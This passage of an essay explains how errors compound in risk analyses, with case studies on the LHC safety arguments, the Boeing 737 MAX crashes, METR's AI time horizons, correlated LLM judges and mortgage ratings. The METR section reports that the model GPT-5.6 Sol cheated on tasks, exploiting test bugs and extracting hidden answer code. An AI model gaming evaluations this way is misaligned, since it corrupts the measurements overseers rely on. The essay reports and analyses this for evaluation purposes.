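Another objection is that the formula might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that this will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for pencils but less clearly for research, because cancelling an experiment can also have bad consequences that nobody foresees, and Ord and colleagues don't say how plausible a mechanism must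 be before the risks no longer cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking warnings of catastrophe seriously even at low probabilities, acknowledges the same problem, usually called Pascal's mugging, in which a person could block almost any activity by claiming that the possible harm was big enough. It also points out that people have to work with rough probabilities when they can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is also a choice.

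The argument also applies to itself, since it could be mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* accepts this and calculates the effect. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the paper is wrong and that readers should take the reported risk of one in a billion at face value. The overall estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported risk. I find the arithmetic convincing, but the argument is strong because an average of very unequal numbers depends mostly on the largest one that we take at all seriously. This makes the conclusion hard to undermine, and it is also why Pascal's mugging is a problem for the argument.

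### Estimating the risk if the argument fails

The total probability of catastrophe then depends almost entirely on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. In the example, this was 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion, and readers could more or less trust the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, so they work backwards from the risk society might accept. They use the example of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, which some people feared would create black holes. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of at most about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound,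 P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15 percent to meet that limit. They think it overly bold to assume such a low value without further argument. They call the numbers illustrative, and the numbers will not persuade a reader who thinks 0.15 percent is already absurdly high for the end of the world.

Past experience is of limited help. No accelerator has destroyed the Earth, but nearly every accelerator would be harmless even if each carried a one-in-a-million risk, and nobody would survive to record a disaster. The errors found in the RHIC papers were also harmless, which is some evidence that P(X | not A) is small, but there were too few of them to show whether it is 1 in 100 or one in a million.

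A better approach is to supply a second argument in case the first one fails. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 safety study of the LHC did this. The physicists argued that any black holes the LHC produced would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, black holes that didn't evaporate should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If both arguments failed, black holes capable of consuming the Earth quickly would also have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers still observe. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the doubt that the previous one leaves. It works to the extent that the arguments don't fail together.

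No number of combined arguments can justify the most extreme probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Anyone who accepts such a figure as an overall estimate must also believe that the chance of an undetected mistake, multiplied by the probability of harm if there is one, is even smaller.

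### The assumption about pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX

Rare catastrophes are an extreme case, and usually nobody can check the argument afterwards. Investigators were able to check it after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, in differently shaped housings, and these tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down whenever a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer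 again five seconds later.

Boeing's analysts knew that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and had to rate how serious that would be. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed their reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The analysts assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement, because the trim wheel beside them would turn and the control column would feel heavier. They also assumed that pilots would act at once to relieve the force on the column and, if the movement continued, would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. According to ThePrint's summary of the Indonesian investigators' report, the analysis allowed pilots one second to recognise a failure and three more to react.

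If pilots reacted that quickly, an unwanted activation would be a manageable nuisance. Boeing therefore rated it "major", the second-lowest of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". AirInsight quotes the finding of Indonesia's investigators, the KNKT, that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Because Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would react quickly, it did not have to do the analysis most likely to reveal that mistake.

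Boeing did test the assumption in a flight simulator, where testers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have done. But Boeing wanted to know how pilots reacted to the movement regardless of its cause, so the testers didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might set it off. The NTSB explains that a faulty sensor can also trigger the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. Pilots in the air had to deal with these warnings as well as the stabilizer movement, and the problems seemed unrelated.

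The official accounts differ on what Boeing tested. Boeing told the NTSB that it had simulated MCAS acting up to its maximum authority. According to AirlineRatings, the KNKT found that Boeing had tested neither the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement that MCAS could command at low speed nor repeated activations.

Three crews experienced the failure in service. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the day before it crashed. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the stick shaker started just after take-off and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, warned that the aircraft was diving. After the stabilizer had moved automatically three times, the captain diagnosed a runaway and switched off the electric trim. According to ThePrint, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds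 to understand and stop MCAS, about 55 times as long as the analysis allowed.

The captain reported a warning light and the speed and altitude disagreements, but he didn't tell the engineer about the stick shaker or the switches. The next day's crew countered more than 20 automatic movements over six minutes and then lost control. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, US regulators had told pilots to use the switches, and the crew apparently did. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Recorded data suggest that they later restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

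In Ord and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of the model. Boeing's assumptions about pilots left out the rest of the cockpit, much as the designers of Castle Bravo left out lithium-7. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and The Jakarta Post (2019) reports that the KNKT told the victims' families these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. The Federal Aviation Administration and industry had warned in a joint study in 2002 that there were no methods for estimating how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design. The NTSB was therefore concerned that other manufacturers' assessments might have the same gap.

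The assumption was one of several causes. The KNKT also examined the replacement of the sensor, the airline's maintenance and the crew's training. A fuller simulation might not have changed the rating, since one of the three crews landed safely. But it would have given Boeing some evidence of how pilots respond to a faulty sensor, instead of only an assumption.

### How METR turns test results into a time horizon

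The analysis can also distort a test's result, even when every item has been marked correctly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

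No single task reveals the horizon. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the two horizons are far apart when β is small.

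Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, and no task is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on the task length at which their success rate falls to one half. METR has to extend the curve to that point, and a shallower curve reaches it at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older models' horizons much less.

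The same weakness can give a model a lower score for doing strictly better. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, has a corrected horizon of about 12 hours, but it sometimes fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR's analyst altered the data so that the model passed all of these short tasks, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because without those failures the curve could be steeper.

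The analyst then tried other defensible choices and recorded what each did to Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to about 35% lower |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower (7 hours 11 minutes) |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 25 to 40% lower |

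The effect of the public tasks mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter, because the drop came almost entirely from five research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization, another possible explanation for the effect.

The correction for task lengths is the least certain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). About four in five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks on the list are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list.

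Nearly all these changes lower the estimate, so they won't average out. Removing the public tasks and correcting the lengths together gives 5 hours 20 minutes. That is at the very bottom of METR's 95 percent confidence interval, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The interval does include the uncertainty from task selection, which METR considers larger than the uncertainty from any of these choices. Quoting "12 hours" alone makes the estimate seem more precise than it is, and one of the original study's main authors complained about this habit in a note published by METR (2026).

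### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the choice of analysis made a much larger difference. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

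METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempt leaves a selected sample, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

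METR still had to assess the risk. It judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Returning to its prior in this way was sensible, and the LessWrong essay would recommend it. But safety evaluations most need to catch models that depart from the trend, and a judgement that relies on the trend is least reliable for those models.

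### Forecasts that use the series

Forecasters extend METR's series to estimate when AI systems could take over substantial projects. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* used it to help predict when a system could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers. Progress during 2025 was mostly between horizons of one and four hours, where the original set had only 14 tasks. The essay *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing conclusions from so few tasks about the arrival of human-level AI or about competition between the US and China.

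How much the errors matter to a forecast depends on whether they affect the level of the series or its growth rate. METR's larger task set, introduced in January 2026, gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. At that rate, cutting a horizon by 20 percent delays the predicted date by about six weeks, and cutting it by 40 percent delays it by a little over three months, both small errors in a forecast made years ahead.

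Errors in the growth rate build up over time. The previous task set had given a slower doubling time of 165 days for the same period. Starting from 12 hours, a model needs nearly four doublings to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes 16 months at the faster rate and almost 21 at the slower one, and the gap widens for longer tasks. The mistake that METR corrected in March was partly an error in the growth rate, because it had inflated the newest models' horizons more than the older ones'. Sol's horizon is 11.3 or 270 hours depending entirely on how METR counts the cheating, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the faster rate.

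## How errors combine across layers

A forecast based on METR's time horizons can contain errors from the tasks, the marking and the fitted curve at the same time. Its total error depends on the size of each error, whether the errors push the forecast in the same direction and whether they tend to occur together.

### Adding errors

Suppose the bridge agency needs a repair budget for 100 bridges. Its engineers estimate the cost of each repair, with a typical error of $10,000. If the errors are random and unrelated, their variances add up, so the variance of the total is 100 × 10,000². The typical error of the total is the square root of that, or $100,000. In general, n independent random errors of size s add up to

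s × √n

Now suppose the engineers all used an old price list, which made every estimate $10,000 too low. These errors don't offset each other, so they add up to n × s, and the budget is $1 million short.

Most real estimates contain both random error and bias. If the estimate for each bridge has a random error of $10,000 and a bias of $1,000, then in a budget for 100 bridges the random errors add up to $100,000 and so do the biases. For 10,000 bridges, the random errors add up to $1 million and the biases to $10 million. A bias too small to notice in any single estimate can therefore account for nearly all the error in a large total.

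A systematic error cancels when it affects two estimates equally and the calculation subtracts one from the other. If the old price list understates two repairs by the same amount, the agency can still tell which costs more. A faulty test can rank systems correctly for the same reason.

### When every claim has to hold

Other predictions are right only if several claims are all true. The agency can close a dangerous bridge in time only if the model flags it, an engineer confirms the flag and a crew arrives soon enough. If each step works 90 percent of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, all three work 72.9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

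A second rule, the sum of doubts, holds even if the steps don't fail independently. Each of the three steps has a 10 percent chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 percent. The sum is never too low, because it includes every case in which a step fails, but it can be too high, because it counts a case twice if two steps fail. The plan therefore works at least 70 percent of the time. It works at most 90 percent of the time, because it can't work more often than its least reliable step.

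Both rules assume that the conclusion follows if every claim is true. The analyst has to add a separate doubt for the chance that it does not.

### A safety case with seven components

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both rules to part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper starts from a published template for arguing that an AI system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release. The paper uses invented details to expand the monitoring part into an argument that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline.

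Three smaller claims support the seven-day limit: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the developer shuts the system down within one more. Each claim needs a piece of evidence and an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if it resembles a real emergency. That makes six components, and the seventh is an assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay.

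Barrett and colleagues first gave the components illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives 17 percent confidence in the seven-day limit. The doubts add up to 150 percent, so their sum gives no useful lower bound on that confidence.

To reach 95 percent confidence overall, the developer would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each of the seven components, if all have the same probability p. The product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927. The sum of doubts allows a total doubt of 5 percent, or 0.71 percent for each component, so p = 0.9929. The two results are close because small independent doubts rarely coincide, so the sum counts few cases twice.

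Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to justify 99.3 percent confidence in any of these claims, given how little anyone understands about advanced AI systems. A complete safety case would be much larger. If it had 70 components, each would need about 99.93 percent confidence.

They also caution against taking the result too literally. The three steps may share a budget, a team and research findings, so they probably aren't independent. The calculation also requires every claim to be true, whereas a developer might be able to support one claim with several arguments. And a developer who writes down every assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves half of them out.

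Meeting the seven-day limit doesn't require all three steps to run to schedule either. If staff revise the safety case in two days instead of five, the developer can take four days over the shutdown and still finish on time. In this respect, the product underestimates the chance of meeting the limit. Barrett and colleagues also mistakenly list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, though the bound holds however the failures are related.

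The method they used, Assurance 2.0, comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who advise using the numbers for comparisons and not reading much into their absolute values. In the example, resolving one doubt about the monitoring would raise confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while resolving one about the shutdown drill would raise it only to 20 percent. If the two investigations took similar effort, the developer would probably do better to investigate the monitoring first. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, however, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

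### How dependence changes a chain

Seven components can give very different results depending on how their failures overlap.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Lowest possible overall (sum of doubts) | Overall if independent (product) | Highest possible overall (failures coincide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 90% | 30% | 48% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 21% | 80% |

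If one underfunded team handles monitoring, revision and shutdown, all three are likely to fail in the same emergencies. A chain fails once one step fails, so further failures in the same emergency do no extra damage to it. For a given failure rate at each step, the chain therefore works more often if the failures coincide than if they are spread over different emergencies. Multiplying the steps' success rates then underestimates the chain's reliability.

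One step may also tend to fail when the other works, for example if the team can only improve its monitoring by skipping shutdown drills. This moves the result towards the lowest figure in the table. An analyst who isn't sure how the failures are related should therefore treat the product as one possible value, and use the sum of doubts as the cautious one.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies in which language models evaluated medical text. None of the studies had measured how errors build up between judges. The review illustrates the possible scale with a hypothetical example in which three judges check a hospital discharge summary in turn, for factual accuracy, drug safety and clarity. If each judge is wrong 15 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one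 is wrong is 1 − 0.85³, or 39 percent.

We should expect this figure to fall if the judges' errors are correlated. Similar judges make their mistakes on the same summaries, so fewer summaries contain a mistake, although the affected ones contain more of them. Li and colleagues write that the figure rises, but their own formula gives a lower figure, about 19 percent, for a correlation of 0.6.

### Why similar judges make weak back-ups

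A back-up helps only if it works when the first component fails, so it helps less when the two tend to fail together. Suppose two inspectors each miss 10 percent of cracks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of cracks get past both. If they always miss the same cracks, the second inspector finds nothing new and 10 percent still go undetected.

Averaging several judges has the same limitation. Suppose that each judge's errors have variance s² and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n ratings has n terms of s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

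s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second part shrinks as the agency adds judges, but the first part stays at r × s². The table shows the typical error of the judges' average when a single judge's typical error is one point.

| Number of judges | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
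| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With a correlation of 0.25 between judges, even an unlimited number of them is only as good as four independent judges. At 0.6, two independent judges would beat any number of these correlated ones. If hiring more inspectors is expensive, the agency may gain more by adding one who uses a different method, such as an ultrasonic scanner.

Li and colleagues made a similar estimate for a majority vote. Three judges reach the wrong verdict if at least two of them are wrong. If each is wrong 15 percent of the time and their errors are independent, this has probability

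3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

Li and colleagues report 0.057, apparently because they left out the last term. They then assume that a correlation of 0.6 moves the error rate 60 percent of the way from the rate for independent judges to the rate for a single judge, which gives 0.061 + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.061) = 0.114. Three similar judges would therefore cost three times as much as one but reduce the error rate only from 15 to 11.4 percent.

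The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption based on a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models agreed 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. This agreement rate is good evidence that models share mistakes, but it isn't a correlation, which also depends on how often both models are wrong. Li and colleagues call their results illustrative and say that hospitals would need to measure the correlation on their own tasks.

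Relying on one model family is a common problem. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 27 used only judges from OpenAI's GPT family. They recommend that developers start with judges from two families, measure how much the judges' errors overlap on cases that experts have labelled, and add more families until the overlap stops falling by a worthwhile amount.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

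Software engineers argued about whether back-ups fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer then runs all the versions and acts on the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, a vote among three good programs should almost never be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs, each of which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

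Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Even without copying from one another, the students could write programs that failed on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had published this explanation in mathematical form in 1985. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two particular programs would fail together on one input in a million. Because both fail only on hard inputs, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in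 10,000.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avižienis, one of its originators, thought the experiment was a poor test of the method. They objected that the problem was small, the programmers were students, and the development process was less rigorous than the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that voting was useless.

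A stricter process might well prevent some shared mistakes, and a vote among programs can make a system more reliable even if their failures overlap. But more careful teams would still find some inputs harder than others, so their programs could still fail on the same inputs. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of separately written programs therefore needs more evidence that the failures are independent than the fact that the programmers worked apart.

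### The ratings of mortgage securities

The rating of American mortgage securities before 2008 shows what can happen when analysts underestimate dependence at two successive layers. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into a security and sold the income from it in slices. The lowest slice took the first losses from defaults, so the top slice was in danger only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Banks then bundled the middle slices of many such securities into a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), which they sliced in the same way. Rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's graded each slice, with AAA as the safest grade.

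A simplified example shows why the top slices were so sensitive to dependence. Suppose a CDO contains ten mortgage securities, and its top slice loses money only if at least five of them fail. In nine periods out of ten the housing market is healthy, and each security has a 2 percent chance of failing. In the tenth there is a slump, and the chance rises to 32 percent. On average, each security has a 5 percent chance of failing.

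| What the analyst assumes | Chance that each security fails | Chance that the top slice loses money |
|---|---|---|
| The market is always healthy | 2% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| The average failure rate is right, but failures are independent | 5% | 1 in 16,000 |
| There are both healthy periods and slumps | 5% | 1 in 54 |

In this example, an analyst who gets every security's failure rate exactly right but treats failures as independent will underestimate the risk to the top slice by a factor of about 300. The correlation between failures is 0.17, which many people would consider low.

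If an analyst's records contain no slump, they include too few failures, and those failures look independent because the common cause never occurred. Together, these two errors make the analyst's estimate too low by a factor of about 25,000.

Most of the rating agencies' detailed loan records came from years of rising house prices, and large-scale lending to borrowers with poor credit was fairly new. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), from the official US investigation, describes how Moody's simulated different paths for the economy but didn't put more weight on falling prices as the boom went on. The agencies allowed for some correlation between securities. S&P, for example, generally used a figure of about 0.3 for those backed by similar loans. But a single moderate figure, chosen largely by judgement, couldn't represent a nationwide slump that hit nearly all of these securities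 together.

The predictions failed at both layers. The first layer consisted of securities backed by loans to borrowers with poor credit. S&P's model gave slices of these securities with a middling BBB rating about a 0.5 percent chance of default within three years, but more than half of those issued between 2005 and 2007 had defaulted by 2009 (MacKenzie, 2011, *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*). The second layer consisted of CDOs, which contained many slices like these. S&P gave AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12 percent chance of default over five years, but about 28 percent of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate (Silver, 2012, *The Signal and the Noise*).

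MacKenzie traces much of the failure to how the agencies organised the work. He drew on 87 interviews, mostly oral histories with people in the industry. In each agency, one group rated mortgage securities using methods developed by home-loan specialists, while a separate group rated CDOs using methods that came from corporate bonds. When banks began building CDOs from mortgage securities, the CDO group took the other group's ratings as inputs and added its own assumptions about correlation. Each group could do its part competently by its own standards without anyone analysing how a fall in house prices would affect the whole structure.

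The two-stage process also made it profitable to repackage middling slices, because the CDO group would give most of the new security a high rating. CDO managers bought huge numbers of these slices and, in MacKenzie's account, displaced the earlier buyers, who had examined the loans more carefully and refused the worst ones. The ratings helped to remove a check on loan quality, which made the old default records an even worse guide to the new loans.

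Many critics put more of the blame on the agencies' incentive to be lenient, since the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings. MacKenzie's account doesn't rule this out. But several banks that built CDOs kept large amounts of the top slices and lost heavily on them when the market collapsed, so many people in those banks probably believed the ratings too.

### When errors don't compound

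Adding another layer doesn't automatically multiply the errors of the earlier ones, although errors do sometimes build up over a system's successive actions. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one stage's mistakes affected the next. It presents a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, based on human reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers. Human reviewers are sometimes wrong, so the researchers wanted to remove mistaken comments from the reference answers.

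Deng and colleagues first used language models to sort the comments by topic. If an author disputed a comment, another model judged which side was right, using the meta-review, an overall assessment of a paper's reviews. PhD students then checked the results for 50 papers. Deng and colleagues weighted the results by the number of words in each review.

When the sorting was correct, the model's verdict on the dispute was wrong for 31.4 percent of the text. When the sorting was wrong, this rose to 47.5 percent. Sorting mistakes therefore made wrong verdicts more likely, but they affected only 11 percent of the text, which contained just 15.7 percent of the text with wrong verdicts. If perfect sorting had reduced the error rate to 31.4 percent everywhere, the overall rate would have fallen only from 33.2 to 31.4 percent. Deng and colleagues would gain far more by improving the verdicts themselves.

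Even the 16-point gap probably overstates the damage done by the sorting, because a confusing paper can cause mistakes at both stages. The wrong verdicts were concentrated in certain papers. No verdicts were wrong in 48 percent of the papers, and every verdict was wrong in 18 percent. Conference acceptance also mattered more than the sorting, with verdicts right about 80 percent of the time for accepted papers and 50 percent for rejected ones. Part of that difference may come from the students, who tended to side with the reviewer when the meta-review was negative.

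The study is small and can't show whether longer chains behave the same way. Deng and colleagues also examined a chain with an extra stage, which grouped comments on the same point before a model settled disputes between reviewers. Only two entries in that chain had mistakes in the earlier stages, too few to estimate the effect of those mistakes.

Even a chain that accumulates errors can be worth using if the alternative is worse. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from their own answers. A model often can't solve a hard problem in one step but can solve its parts. A simple rule or another model combines the partial answers, and the original model trains on the result.

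Shin and colleagues prove a limit on the errors in these combined answers:

combined error ≤ chance that at least one part is wrong + chance that the combining rule fails even with correct parts

This bound is again a sum of doubts, so the errors don't need to be independent. Combined answers are more accurate than direct ones whenever the bound is smaller than the model's error rate when it answers the whole problem directly. For example, if a problem has three parts that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, and the combining rule fails 2 percent of the time, the combined answer is wrong at most 17 percent of the time. If the model gets 40 percent of such problems wrong when it answers directly, it should use the chain.

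One study tested three models on questions that need several facts, such as the year in which the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The model first had to name George III and then give the year of his death, 1820. In the first round of training, the answers reached by combining these steps were right only 45 percent of the time for the smallest model and 65 percent for the largest. Training on these answers still made all three models better at answering such questions directly, without the intermediate steps. Training on their direct guesses made little difference.

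The quality of the parts still matters a great deal. In another experiment, small models learned to find routes through a series of connected rooms. After the same number of training rounds, a model that began with 99.4 percent accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9 percent on series of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9 percent averaged only 19.4 percent.

Making the parts more accurate doesn't correct an error in the rule that combines them. Shin and colleagues also had models add long numbers by splitting them into blocks, adding the blocks and joining the results. For 1160 + 2245, a model adds 11 + 22 to get 33 and 60 + 45 to get 105, and the rule joins these to give 33105. Both partial sums are correct, but the rule doesn't carry the 1 from 105, so it misses the right answer, 3405. When the researchers left such cases in the training data, the models improved at first and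 then got worse. The models made progress again when the researchers removed these cases, which they could do because they knew exactly when the rule would fail. The agencies that rated mortgage securities had no such list of cases where their own method of combining ratings would fail.

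## Why errors grow after release

An acceptance test measures a system's errors at one moment, on one set of cases. After release, the same system can make more mistakes, or more serious ones, even if its code doesn't change. The bridge agency's model may be used on bridges unlike those in the archive. Where one decision builds on another, a single wrong flag can lead to situations that the archive doesn't cover. Engineers who keep adjusting the model to raise its score can train it to reproduce the test's mistakes. Once the model's flags determine which bridges get a close inspection, they also determine what goes into next year's archive.

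### When the cases change

Suppose the model misjudges 4 percent of highway bridges and 20 percent of bridges on farm roads. If 95 percent of the test bridges are on highways and the rest are on farm roads, the model's error rate on the test is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.8 percent. If a county with half its bridges on highways and half on farm roads then adopts the model, the error rate there is 12 percent.

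Distribution shift of this kind does no harm if the model is equally accurate on every kind of case. If it isn't, the agency can predict the new overall error rate from the test's error rate for each kind of case, as long as it knows the new mix. It can't do this when a new kind of case appears, such as a type of steel that cracks without rusting first, because the test gives no error rate for it.

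### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment helps, but doctors often can't tell at the time whether a patient has sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to warn doctors of sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

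Epic built its sepsis model from the records of 405,000 patient encounters. It used billing codes to label which patients had sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both labels are proxies. Hospitals differ in how they bill, and MedCity News (2021) quotes the objection that the model had in effect learned which patients would be billed for sepsis. The onset label also depends on when a clinician noticed the disease.

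Epic reported ranking scores between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, on the scale used in the heart study, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) later tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a ranking score of 0.63, using a definition of sepsis closer to the official ones and leaving out predictions that came too late to help.

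Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. With the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). Wong, Otles and colleagues counted 183 cases in which the model flagged a patient whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

The Michigan team had changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing all at once, so the drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 doesn't by itself show that the model failed because the hospital was new, though many people took it that way. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of timing. It used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's scores counted.

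| Scores that count | Ranking score | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor was already worried. This looks like another Clever Hans effect. Part of the drop in the model's performance would happen to any model, because hospitals have recorded less about a patient early in a stay. But its ranking score of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance at the only time when an alert could tell doctors something new.

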